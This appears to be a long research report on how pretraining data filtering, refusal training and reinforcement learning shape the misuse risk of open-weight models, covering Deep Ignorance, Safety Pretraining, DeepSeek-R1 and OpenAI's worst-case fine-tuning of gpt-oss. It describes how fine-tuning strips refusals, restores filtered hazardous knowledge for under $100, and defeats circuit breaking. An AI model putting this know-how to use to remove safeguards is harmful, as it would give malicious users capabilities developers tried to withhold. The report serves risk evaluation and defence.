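Refusal training seems to build on representations that models learn in pretraining. The base and chat versions of Gemma 2 and Qwen 1.5 represented refusal in much the same way, though the match was weaker for LLaMA. Kazemi, Chegini and Safi (2026) found in *A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment* that four Qwen3 base models had signals that largely separated harmful from harmless requests before alignment training.

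None of this makes a base model much harder to misuse. In *TamperBench*, the smaller base models without special defenses reached about the same harmfulness scores as chat models once researchers had fine-tuned both. The refusals are a bigger problem for evaluators. A tester who asks a raw base model harmful questions and gets many refusals may conclude that it offers little help, and credit the chat version with help that the base model could also have given.

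### Teaching refusal during pretraining

In *Safety Pretraining*, a team mostly from Carnegie Mellon University tried to make base models safer. They scored web text for harmfulness from 0 to 5 and had a language model rewrite moderately harmful passages to explain the risks. They turned the worst passages into conversations in which an assistant declines a request, and into educational texts about why the behavior is wrong. They also inserted a warning tag at random points in harmful text so that the model would learn to associate the tag with harm.

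A model with 1.7 billion parameters, pretrained on this data, completed 11% of unsafe prompts before any post-training, compared with 44% for a model with standard pretraining. The prompts were the beginnings of harmful texts, a format that suits a base model better than questions do.

The developers then gave both models the same instruction tuning, including examples of refusals, after which both complied with almost no harmful requests. The difference between the models returned when the developers fine-tuned them on grade-school mathematics, training that is harmless in itself but tends to weaken refusals.

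| Pretraining data | Harmful requests the model complied with after the mathematics training |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest web text | 43.8% |
| Safest text and rewritten harmful text | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusal conversations | 25.1% |
| The same, with moral education | 20.0% |

Adding the warning tags reduced the figure to about 8%. The tags can also help steer the model as it writes, by dropping continuations likely to lead to a tag. A company can do this on its own servers, but someone who has downloaded the weights can skip this step.

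Surprisingly, removing harmful text made the model slightly more compliant (second row). The developers suggest that a model trained without harmful material doesn't learn how to respond to it.

For *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of the same size on 600 billion tokens, introducing the rewritten text, refusals and tags at the start, after 20% of the tokens or after 60%. They pretrained another model only on safe text.

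With ordinary text generation, base models were safest when the new material was introduced after 20% or 60% of pretraining. The model trained only on safe text was again the least safe. After fine-tuning on mathematics, introducing the material at about 20% worked best. Including it from the beginning worked better when the tags steered the output, and also made it easier to distinguish harmful from harmless text using the model's internal activity.

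Models that started training on the safety material earlier were also trained on more of it, so the experiment doesn't fully separate timing from quantity. Quantity alone can't explain the results, though, because the models trained on the most safety material weren't consistently the safest. Average scores on general tests stayed between 35.6% and 37.2%, so the added safety didn't come from reduced capability.

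These results concern refusals that weaken by accident, but someone who downloads a model for a harmful purpose can train it on harmful examples instead of mathematics problems. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) tested versions of a filtered model from *Safety Pretraining* against deliberate attacks and found that they weren't consistently harder to fine-tune for harmful use than unfiltered models. Rewriting harmful passages is also meant to preserve the facts in them, so any useful knowledge they contain remains after someone removes the refusals.

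### Removing the knowledge

In their main experiment, O'Brien and colleagues at the nonprofit research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the University of Oxford tried to keep a model from learning hazardous facts. They pretrained several models with 6.9 billion parameters, each on about 550 billion tokens. They trained one on the full dataset and the others on data from which they had removed documents about biology that might be relevant to weapons.

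A language model compiled a list of 6,178 technical terms from expert-selected scientific papers. The strong filter removed every document containing at least two of these terms, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of pretraining and 9.36% in a shorter final phase with higher-quality text. In a test on labelled documents, the list caught 98% of the relevant ones, but more than half of the documents it flagged were harmless.

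The weak filter was identical in the main phase, but in the final phase a small trained classifier reviewed the flagged documents and cleared about half of them. Even when the team used the classifier in both phases, filtering added less than 1% to the computing power needed for training.

O'Brien and colleagues measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test. Its questions are harmless but cover facts related to hazardous knowledge. Choosing the longest answer every time gives a score of 46%, so they removed 405 questions that three other models had all answered correctly from the answer choices alone. In a second version of the test, the model had to rate each answer without comparing it with the others.

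| Model | Hazardous knowledge, multiple choice | Hazardous knowledge, answers rated separately | General knowledge (MMLU) | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |

Guessing would give about 25% on the first three tests. The strongly filtered model was therefore at chance when it rated answers separately, but about 10 points above chance on multiple choice. The filter removed only about 42% of the unfiltered model's multiple-choice advantage over guessing. Some of the remaining advantage may come from general biology knowledge or from clues in the answer options, which the second version makes harder to exploit.

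The general scores changed little. The strongly filtered model scored 1.7 points lower than the unfiltered model on MMLU, a broad test of school and university subjects, and the weakly filtered model's score was almost unchanged. The weakly filtered model scored higher than the unfiltered model on the four-test average, probably because its final training phase contained a different selection of scientific text.

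### How long the ignorance lasts

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the removed subjects by fine-tuning them on 24,453 papers, including papers that the test questions were drawn from. The longest runs took 10,000 steps and covered about 305 million tokens.

The filtered models reportedly resisted this training throughout. Earlier safeguards that developers added after pretraining typically failed within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text didn't give the filtered models hazardous knowledge either, although it quickly undid circuit breaking, a safeguard that disrupts a model's internal processing of dangerous topics.

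But 305 million tokens is only about 1/1,800 of the number used in pretraining. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) treat it as roughly the amount needed to recover the lost performance. They estimate that a training run of that size would cost about $50 in rented computing power, and at any rate less than $100.

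That estimate assumes that the person already has suitable training data and knows how to use it. O'Brien and colleagues expect the data to be the harder part. They think that collecting good data for an attack could cost tens of thousands of dollars and require experts; creating the WMDP tests and datasets cost more than $200,000. Data on truly dangerous methods might be even harder to collect. Nobody has measured how good the data must be, so the real cost could be anywhere from the price of the computing power to much more.

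More basically, the filtered models could still understand and use the facts they lacked when given them. The team generated 1,000 questions from the abstracts of scientific papers and asked each one with and without the relevant abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well when they could read the abstract, and a model connected to a search engine could look up such facts itself.

Adding circuit breaking stopped the models from using the supplied abstracts, but it failed when the team also fine-tuned the models. None of the defenses they tested withstood this combined attack.

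Filtering is therefore most useful against someone who can't find the right documents. In the computer trial by Zhang and colleagues, novices with models lost their advantage on one virology problem when everyone received the key paper. A filtered model would be little help in finding such a paper from memory, but it could still explain the paper to a novice who had it.

The experiment covered one subject and one model size, and it tested factual knowledge rather than practical help. The models were weak by current standards. The team gave them no separate instruction tuning and did not compare a filtered base model with a chat model made from it.

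### Why removing harmful text can have opposite effects

In *Safety Pretraining*, a model trained only on safe text complied with more harmful requests. In *Deep Ignorance*, models trained without text on hazardous biology had less knowledge of it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the results differ because the filters were meant to remove different things. A scientific fact is precise and appears in relatively few documents, so a model that isn't trained on them is unlikely to infer it. Being rude or trying to comply with a harmful request takes no precise knowledge, and a model can learn to do either from almost any text.

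This is still a hypothesis, but it fits both sets of results. It also means that a filtered model can comply with a request for help with a weapon but lack the knowledge to provide it. Low compliance and low knowledge both reduce the harmfulness score, but they need different explanations.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, found that models that had seen little medical text learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered model did. They used medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject. The result suggests that a model doesn't have to know about a dangerous subject to learn to refuse questions about it, so a developer could use filtering and refusal training together.

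### Larger models

Rathi and Radford also tested whether filtering still works as models grow, using models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Their best method removed individual medical words and passages from the training text instead of discarding whole documents.

The effect of filtering grew with model size. At 1.8 billion parameters, an unfiltered model needed only 1/7,000 as much computing power to predict medical text as well as the filtered model. When whole documents were discarded instead, it needed about 1/30 as much. The filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions but did not get noticeably worse at other subjects.

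The factor of 7,000 describes how well the models predict text, and doesn't translate directly into how much less they help a user. The exam results are more useful here because Rathi and Radford tested the models after instruction tuning, which taught them to answer questions but didn't bring back the missing medical knowledge.

The effects of filtering also seemed to last longer than those of attempts to remove knowledge after pretraining. In the researchers' tests, filtering was ten times more robust to adversarial fine-tuning than a leading removal method. They conclude that a capability is extremely hard to remove once a base model has it.

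### Protein models and the meaning of durable

In October 2026, AISI published a less encouraging result for models trained on proteins instead of human language. These models learn to predict missing amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, in a sequence. Biologists use them to estimate, for example, how a mutation will affect a protein. AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) notes that developers have sometimes cited filtering to justify releasing model weights.

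Maiwald and colleagues trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the training data. Filtering out viral proteins made the models worse at predicting them and barely changed their predictions for other proteins. As in the experiments with medical text, the effect was larger in larger models.

Predictions about mutations were scored by how closely the model's ranking matched laboratory results, where 1 is a perfect match. From the smallest model to the largest, scores on viral proteins rose by 0.196 for the unfiltered models and 0.071 for the filtered ones. Scores on other proteins rose by about 0.23 for both. Most of the effect of filtering came from a single family of viruses.

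Maiwald and colleagues then restored nearly all of the lost performance by fine-tuning the filtered models on the excluded sequences. The computing time for the largest model cost between $47 and $79. Most of the relevant protein data is public, so it would be easier to collect than the papers used in *Deep Ignorance*.

AISI accordingly describes filtering as effective and selective but "not necessarily durable against fine-tuning". This conflicts with *Deep Ignorance* less than it seems to, because the two judge durability differently. *Deep Ignorance* compared filtering with safeguards added after pretraining, and by that standard filtering lasted a long time. Maiwald and colleagues found that undoing it would cost less than $100 in both cases.

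The protein models needed more retraining relative to their pretraining. They recovered within 1.4 billion tokens, or about 0.4% of the 315 billion in their pretraining, while the longest runs in *Deep Ignorance* amounted to less than 0.1% of pretraining. The comparison is rough because the models and tests were so different.

Recovery took more resources as the protein models got larger, so the resources needed might become a real obstacle for much larger ones. Maiwald and colleagues trained only one model for each combination of size and filter, and none had more than 3 billion parameters. They also measured predictions about viral proteins, which aren't the same as the ability to cause harm.

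### What filtering changes in the comparison

A chat model stripped of its refusals and a tuned base model from the same family share their pretraining. If the developer removed hazardous text from the pretraining data, both models lack much of the same knowledge, and removing refusals won't restore it. Comparing the two may therefore show no benefit from filtering.

For example, suppose an older, unfiltered public model scores 45 out of 100 on a test of harmful help.

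| New release | Tuned base model | Stripped chat model | Chat version's lead over its base model | Chat version's lead over the older model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without filtering | 50 | 55 | 5 | 10 |
| With filtering | 30 | 35 | 5 | −10 |

The chat version scores five points higher than its base model in both cases. But the unfiltered release scores ten points higher than the older model, which gives a malicious user a reason to switch, while the filtered release gives them none. A developer who wants to know whether filtering reduced the marginal risk has to compare the release with other public models.

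Because the older model is still available, filtering the new release can only prevent it from adding to the help people can already get. Filtering therefore helps most when the new model would otherwise have been the most capable one people could download.

The two scores may not fall by the same amount. A developer could reintroduce some of the missing facts during post-training, for example through scientific questions with worked answers, which would give the chat model knowledge that its base model lacks. Post-training could also make the chat model better at using documents in the prompt. An evaluator should therefore test both models with and without relevant documents, and give both the same search tools.

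Fine-tuning also complicates the choice of baseline. Tuning a filtered base model on harmless instructions shows what it offers someone without hazardous data, but not what someone with that data could do by retraining the model on the missing subject. That person could also train an unfiltered public model on the same data, so the filtered model still might not be their best option.

Evaluators often can't tell whether a base model is refusing or was trained without hazardous text. Several leading developers have said that they filter harmful text from pretraining data, including OpenAI for its open-weight gpt-oss models. But O'Brien and colleagues found that none had given precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they checked the result. If a base model from one of these developers scores poorly on hazardous questions, it may be refusing, failing to follow the format or lacking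 the facts. Some fine-tuning on harmless data can usually fix the first two problems, so a score that stays low afterwards is better evidence of missing knowledge.

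## DeepSeek-R1: capability and reliability added after pretraining

A model that can recall every fact a task requires can still fail by making a calculation error or by writing parts of a long program that don't fit together. Most of the evidence that tuned base models perform nearly as well as chat models involves models from 2022 to 2024, when post-training mainly trained them to respond in a useful form. For example, the GPT-4 base and chat models had nearly equal exam averages.

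In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1-Zero and R1, two open-weight models that post-training had changed much more. Both started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model with 671 billion parameters. DeepSeek described their training in a preprint, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), and in *Nature* in September 2025. DeepSeek had already made an ordinary chat model, DeepSeek-V3, from the same base, so comparing the three finished models shows how much the result depends on post-training.

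### How R1-Zero learned to reason

For R1-Zero, DeepSeek skipped instruction tuning and applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, describe a training step that works like this:

1. The training program selects 32 questions with answers it can check, such as mathematics and programming problems.
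2. The model writes 16 responses to each question, with its reasoning first and its answer at the end.
3. The program scores each response. It compares a mathematical answer with the correct one, or runs the model's code on a set of tests. It also rewards the right format.
4. The program compares each score with the others for the same question and adjusts the weights to make the better responses more likely.

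For the last step, it calculates an advantage for each response:

advantage = (reward − mean reward for the question) / standard deviation of those rewards

Suppose 4 of the 16 responses are correct and a correct answer earns one point. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct response has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the four correct responses more likely and the twelve wrong ones less likely. If all 16 are wrong, they all have the same reward, so the model learns nothing about how to solve that question.

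DeepSeek ran 10,400 of these steps, or about 5.3 million responses. R1-Zero's score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The score reached 86.7% when DeepSeek took the most common of several answers to each question. The responses also grew longer, and words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as frequent, although DeepSeek hadn't given the model examples of how to check its work.

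The 15.6% probably understates what the base model could do, because the prompt included no solved examples. Memorized answers are unlikely to explain the rise. The base model's training data ends in July 2024, so it could have included discussions of that year's AIME, but DeepSeek removed passages that matched test questions. R1-Zero also scored 88.1% on a Chinese mathematics contest from after the cutoff, compared with 43.2% for the V3 chat model.

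The base model's pretraining data already contained a lot of reasoning. According to the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, it included a large amount of mathematics and code, and some web pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek thinks this data helped the base model produce plausible solutions that reinforcement learning could then favor.

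### Three finished models from one base

| Test | V3 chat model | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 88.5% | 88.8% | 90.8% |
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 24.9% | 30.3% | 30.1% |
| Difficult science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 59.1% | 75.8% | 71.5% |
| Mathematics contest (AIME 2024) | 39.2% | 77.9% | 79.8% |
| Programming contests (Codeforces rating) | 1,134 | 1,444 | 2,029 |
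| Repairing real software (SWE-bench Verified) | 42.0% | 43.2% | 49.2% |
| Following format instructions (IF-Eval) | 86.1% | 46.6% | 83.3% |

V3 and R1 contain roughly the same amount of knowledge, but R1 solves twice as many of the contest mathematics problems. An evaluator who compared a stripped V3 with a tuned version of the base model might reasonably conclude that DeepSeek's post-training added little. The same comparison with R1 could show a large gain, at least in mathematics and contest programming. A result for one chat model therefore doesn't show how much post-training will add to a later chat model from the same base.

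The gains also depended on which tasks DeepSeek trained on. R1 scored only about seven points higher than V3 at repairing software. Guo and colleagues explain that they hadn't used reinforcement learning extensively for software engineering because checking each attempt took too long. That limit applied to one developer in early 2025, and a model trained heavily on software engineering could gain much more.

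R1-Zero was a poor assistant because its output mixed English and Chinese and was hard to read. To make R1, DeepSeek went back to the base model and tuned it on a few thousand conversational examples, then applied reinforcement learning, another round of tuning and more reinforcement learning. After tuning on the conversational examples alone, the model scored 59.0% on AIME, well below R1-Zero, and the next round of reinforcement learning raised this to 74.0%. A base model tuned only on conversational examples would therefore be too weak a baseline here.

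DeepSeek gave R1 refusal training but not R1-Zero. It trained a safety reward model on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe, and used it in R1's final training stage. R1-Zero's rewards covered only accuracy and format. Because DeepSeek published both models, a malicious user could get much of the new reasoning ability from R1-Zero without having to remove any refusal training. R1-Zero might still refuse some requests, as base models sometimes do.

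Guo and colleagues warn that better reasoning can make a harmful plan more workable. This is plausible, but a mathematics score doesn't measure it.

### What the training cost

The reinforcement learning was cheap compared with pretraining. DeepSeek's figures assume a rental price of $2 an hour for each H800 chip:

| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating data for supervised tuning | 5,000 | $10,000 |
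| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

The total excludes the cost of pretraining the base model, which Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek r1* puts at 2.66 million chip-hours, or about $5.3 million at the same price. The training that produced R1-Zero and R1 cost about 5.5% as much as pretraining. For InstructGPT, the corresponding share was 1.6%, measured in computing power. DeepSeek's figures also exclude salaries and the earlier experiments on a smaller model.

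A well-funded group could afford the $202,000 needed to train a base model in the same way, but it would also need 512 chips for more than a week, a large set of questions with checkable answers, and people who could keep the training stable. Most malicious users would find it far easier to download R1 or R1-Zero. The developer's post-training gave these users something they probably couldn't have produced themselves. That was much less true of the simple instruction tuning of 2023.

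Once DeepSeek had released R1, however, others could cheaply copy some of its ability through distillation, training one model on another's responses. DeepSeek itself trained six smaller models from the Qwen and Llama families on 800,000 examples. A base model tuned on R1's reasoning is now a realistic alternative for a malicious user, so it belongs in the baseline for newer releases. But its score partly reflects DeepSeek's post-training, so it doesn't measure what pretraining alone provides.

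### Many attempts at one problem

A low score could mean that a model can't solve a problem, or that it solves it only occasionally. To distinguish between the two, researchers use pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model with a 5% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64% chance of solving it at least once in 20 attempts.

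Testers don't know p in advance, so they generate n responses, count the number c that are correct and estimate

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k responses from n. If one of four responses is correct, for example, half of the possible pairs include it, so pass@2 is 50%.

The first formula applies to a single problem and gives misleading results when applied to the average score on a whole test. One small base model, Qwen2.5-7B, solved an average of 9.9% of a set of mathematics problems in one attempt. The formula would predict a near-perfect score after 256 attempts, but the model scored 67.2% because it solved some problems often and others never.

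More importantly for misuse, the 64% in the first example helps only someone who can recognize the correct answer. A person who picks one of the 20 answers at random still has a 5% chance of being right. Even fairly good judgment may not be enough. Out of 1,000 answers from this model, someone who accepts 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones would accept 45 of the 50 correct answers and 190 of the 950 wrong ones. About four in five of the accepted answers would be wrong.

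### New abilities or better odds

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) used pass@k to test whether reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards gives a model new abilities. They compared base models of up to 32 billion parameters with versions trained this way. The trained versions did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. The figures below are from one of the researchers' own training runs on Qwen2.5-7B.

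| Training steps | Training problems: 1 attempt / 256 attempts | New problems: 1 attempt / 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9% / 67.2% | 10.2% / 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% / 66.3% | 25.1% / 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% / 65.3% | 27.1% / 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% / 64.3% | 28.3% / 63.9% |

Training nearly tripled the model's chance of solving a new problem at the first attempt, but slightly reduced the share of problems it could solve at all. On AIME 2024, another trained version of the same model solved 19 of the 30 problems at least once, while the base model solved those 19 and four more. Yue and colleagues concluded that this kind of training makes a model more likely to use reasoning it already had. Distillation was an exception. A model trained on a stronger model's reasoning beat its base model however many attempts both had.

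If the base model already contains the right reasoning, a better way of choosing its output might elicit that reasoning without further training. Karan and Du (2025) tested this idea in *Reasoning with Sampling*, using a method that favors complete responses to which the base model assigns high probability. Ordinary text generation chooses one token at a time.

A two-token example from their paper shows the difference. Suppose a model gives "ab" a probability of 40%, and "ba" and "bb" 25% each. (These are illustrative figures; the remaining probability is left over, and only the relative sizes matter.)

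The model is more likely to begin with "b", even though its most likely response begins with "a". Squaring the probabilities of the complete responses gives "ab" a weight of 0.16, against 0.0625 for each of the others, so sampling by these weights usually produces a response that begins with "a". Karan and Du raised the probabilities to the fourth power.

| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, one final answer | Mathematics (MATH500) | Programming (HumanEval) | Science (GPQA) |
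|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Base model, low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Base model, Karan and Du's method | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| After reinforcement learning on mathematics | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

Lowering the temperature, a standard setting, makes a model favor its most likely tokens. This produced two thirds of the gain in mathematics that reinforcement learning did. The new method produced most of the rest but generated about nine times as many tokens. Unlike making repeated attempts, the new method doesn't require anyone to recognize the correct answer.

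Karan and Du tested only small models, one of them already tuned to follow instructions, and compared their method with reinforcement learning on mathematics alone. A developer's full post-training would be harder to match. The method also relies on likely answers being correct, and they may not be in subjects where the internet repeats many mistakes.

### What longer training changes

One objection to the findings of Yue and colleagues is that a model can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, especially if it has hundreds of attempts. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) proposes counting an attempt only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct. By that measure, reinforcement learning improved results for any number of attempts. But lucky guesses can't easily explain Yue and colleagues' programming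 results, because the code had to pass a set of tests. They also read the responses to the hardest grade-school problems that the models solved. The base model reasoned correctly at least once on 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model on 23.

Averages can also hide new abilities. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed problems that a base model had failed in all 256 attempts. The model became able to solve some of them during reinforcement learning but lost the ability to solve a larger number of other problems, so the overall score didn't show the gain. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) attributes the limits of standard training to the lack of reward when every attempt fails, and proposes a curriculum of training problems as a remedy.

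Longer training may also add capability. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found that 2,000 more steps after an apparent plateau raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%, even when formatting mistakes didn't count as errors. In a separate test, a small base model retried 29 problems that it had got wrong and its trained version had got right. It solved each one within 64 attempts.

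In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) applied reinforcement learning to a trillion-parameter base model. They describe the model learning to solve more problems in an early phase, then becoming more reliable at those problems over a long second phase. This suggests that each side of the dispute could be right about a different stage of training. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) similarly calls the success of reinforcement learning "highly contingent" and says new abilities are most likely on problems just beyond what the base model can do.

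None of these experiments shows how many attempts DeepSeek-V3-Base would need to match R1-Zero. The run in the table above used about 460,000 responses to train a 7-billion-parameter model. DeepSeek used more than ten times as many to train a model almost 100 times as large, and the base model may not be able to catch up at that scale.

The dispute matters less for misuse than it might seem, because both sides agree that the trained model is much more likely to be right the first time. Someone who can't check the answers benefits greatly from that, even if the base model could have produced the same answer on its hundredth attempt.

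### Ten steps in a row

Reliability matters even more in tasks with many steps, because each step is another chance to fail. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes a ten-step task 35% of the time, while a model that is 99% reliable per step completes it 90% of the time. Over 50 steps, the figures are 0.5% and 61%, so the less reliable model would need nearly 200 complete attempts, on average, to succeed once.

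These calculations assume that nobody can correct a mistake. If a user can tell when a step has failed and retry it once, a model that succeeds 90% of the time completes 1 − 0.1² = 99% of steps, provided the second attempt is independent of the first. Its chance of completing ten steps then rises from 35% to 90%.

Much of the benefit of reinforcement learning in agents seems to come from correcting mistakes. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on a programming task and a simple navigation game. They then gave the original and trained models the same situations and compared their next steps.

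| Comparison | Programming | Navigation game |
|---|---|---|
| Situations where the trained model chose the better next step | 46.8% | 42.8% |
| The same, just after a mistake | 67.3% | 65.7% |
| Tasks completed after a mistake, original model | 22.9% | 38.6% |
| Tasks completed after a mistake, trained model | 38.5% | 51.3% |

The trained model usually wasn't better at choosing a single step, but it recovered from mistakes more often. Its advantage shrank, and on some tasks disappeared or reversed, when Zhu and colleagues allowed only a few steps. A test that uses single questions or stops an agent early could therefore miss most of what such training adds.

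The trained agents also stayed ahead as the number of attempts increased, unlike the models that Yue and colleagues tested on single problems. Zhai, Shao and colleagues had reported a similar result in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) for questions that require two searches, where the second depends on what the first finds. With 64 attempts per question and up to five rounds of searching per attempt, the original model solved 77 of 100 questions and the trained model solved 81. On mathematics problems without search, both solved 84.

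The trained model solved five questions that the original couldn't and failed one that the original solved. This net gain of four is weak evidence because it could easily be due to chance. Zhai and colleagues call their starting model "base", although it was an instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5. Their study therefore measures what reinforcement learning added to a model that could already follow instructions, which is only part of the difference between a pretrained checkpoint and a finished agent.

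### When the user can see a failure

Success in cyber tasks is often easy to see, such as when a program runs or a test system grants access. A skilled user can check many attempts automatically, so a base model that succeeds only occasionally may still be useful. Its disadvantage compared with a stripped reasoning model is then partly the added time and computing costs.

But reinforcement learning also works well on tasks that a program can check, and Guo and colleagues expect it to surpass human ability wherever a reliable check exists. The developer's post-training could therefore add a lot of capability on cyber tasks, even if repeated attempts with the base model recover some of the difference. Repeated attempts help least when the task is long or a failed attempt has consequences. For example, someone attacking a defended network may alert its owners on the first try.

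Readers often can't spot a mistake in laboratory advice, because a wrong procedure can look as convincing as a correct one. A failed experiment may take days and still not show which step went wrong. Asking the model 20 times could leave a novice with 20 different answers and no way to choose between them. The chance that the model's first answer is right then matters most, so even a modest improvement in reliability could be valuable.

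How much more useful a chat model is than its base model could vary greatly with the user's expertise. Expertise also mattered in the Llama 2 hackathon, where the researchers got much more out of the model than the participants did. A trained biologist may get useful help from an unreliable base model, while a novice needs the more reliable chat version.

It is uncertain how much reasoning training improves laboratory advice. Guo and colleagues say that reinforcement learning is harder to extend to tasks without a dependable reward, and a program can't tell whether a written procedure would work in a laboratory. R1-Zero scored almost 17 points higher than V3 on difficult science questions, so the benefits extend beyond mathematics and programming. But those were multiple-choice questions with known answers, and answering them is very different from guiding someone through an experiment.

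### The missing scores for base models

The most useful evidence would compare a recent base checkpoint with its own post-trained version on agentic tasks or tests of dual-use knowledge (knowledge with both harmless and harmful applications). No such scores from 2026 seem to be easily available, though a developer may have published some in a technical report. The agent experiments started from models that could already follow instructions, and most results for true base models concern mathematics and programming.

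Developers do test their base models on hard reasoning problems. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) uses pass@k with many attempts because base models often make formatting mistakes and their results vary greatly between attempts. It reports that two other recent base models, from the Qwen and Nemotron families, can solve difficult tasks without examples in the prompt, though rarely. Examples can also hurt performance because they may limit how long the model reasons. A single attempt with a standard prompt would make all of these models look weaker than they are.

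Until direct comparisons exist, an evaluator can't assume that a tuned base model is nearly as useful as a stripped reasoning model, even though tuning a base model often came close to stripping a released one for simple requests in 2023. A fair test would give both models enough steps to recover from mistakes. It would also report success after one attempt and after many, but count the many-attempt score only where the intended user could tell which attempt succeeded. The relevant score might be the one after 100 attempts for a programmer with an automatic test, but it would usually be the one after a single attempt for a novice following laboratory instructions.

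## gpt-oss and Inkling: release decisions measured against other open models

Before publishing a model's weights, a developer can train the model to be as dangerous as possible, as an attacker might, and compare it with models people can already download. OpenAI did this in 2025 for gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, did something similar in 2026 for its Inkling models. Both companies concluded that publishing would add little risk, and neither reported a comparison with a base model.

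### An attacker with a seven-figure budget

OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025 in two sizes. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tested a nearly finished version of the larger model, gpt-oss-120b. Developers of open models had usually reported how often the published version refuses harmful requests. Wallace and colleagues objected that determined attackers will modify that version.

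The researchers imagined an attacker who understands machine learning, can gather specialist data and can spend a seven-figure dollar sum on computing power, but can't build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. To estimate what this attacker could do, they gave gpt-oss more reinforcement learning on the system OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models. They made one version that complies with harmful requests. They also trained gpt-oss to excel at biology using a web browser, and separately at breaking into computer systems.

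The compliant version refused almost nothing and kept its scores on general tests such as GPQA, a set of difficult science questions also used to test R1. An attacker with OpenAI's skills could therefore remove the model's refusals with little or no loss of general ability. Cruder attempts can degrade a model more. In Halloran's study, the fine-tuned models became clearly less helpful.

OpenAI judges its models against a level of risk it calls High. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help making a known biological threat, beyond what they could get otherwise. OpenAI had placed its closed reasoning model o3 below High in both biology and cybersecurity, so if gpt-oss stayed below o3 even after the extra training, it was presumably below High too.

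### Results in biology

The researchers used four tests of their own to compare gpt-oss with three open-weight models: DeepSeek's R1-0528 (an update of R1), Kimi K2 from the Chinese company Moonshot, and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking.

| Test | Task | gpt-oss after biology training, against the open models |
|---|---|---|
| Tacit Knowledge | Multiple-choice questions on practical know-how | About level with Kimi K2 |
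| ProtocolQA | Find errors in laboratory protocols | Slightly ahead of R1-0528 |
| Gryphon Free Response | Long written answers about biological threats | Within the margin of error of all three |
| TroubleshootingBench | Explain what went wrong in protocols that aren't online | Significantly ahead of all three |

The trained model beat o3 by one point on Tacit Knowledge and scored lower on the other three tests. SecureBio ran four more tests, on which gpt-oss averaged about the same as o3 and roughly three to five points higher than R1-0528 with a browser. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out too late for SecureBio to include them.

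Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and from the browser. On Gryphon Free Response, for example, the published model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the trained version scored higher than human experts. The trained version was still worse than experts at finding errors in protocols, even though the researchers had created training data for that skill.

TroubleshootingBench is the best evidence that gpt-oss added something new. Experts with doctorates wrote the questions from protocols they had used in their own laboratories, so a model can't just recall a published answer. The original gpt-oss also scored significantly higher than the three rival models on this test, so the attacker's training alone can't explain the lead. Diagnosing a failed experiment is close to the help a novice would need most. But the test covers only 52 protocols.

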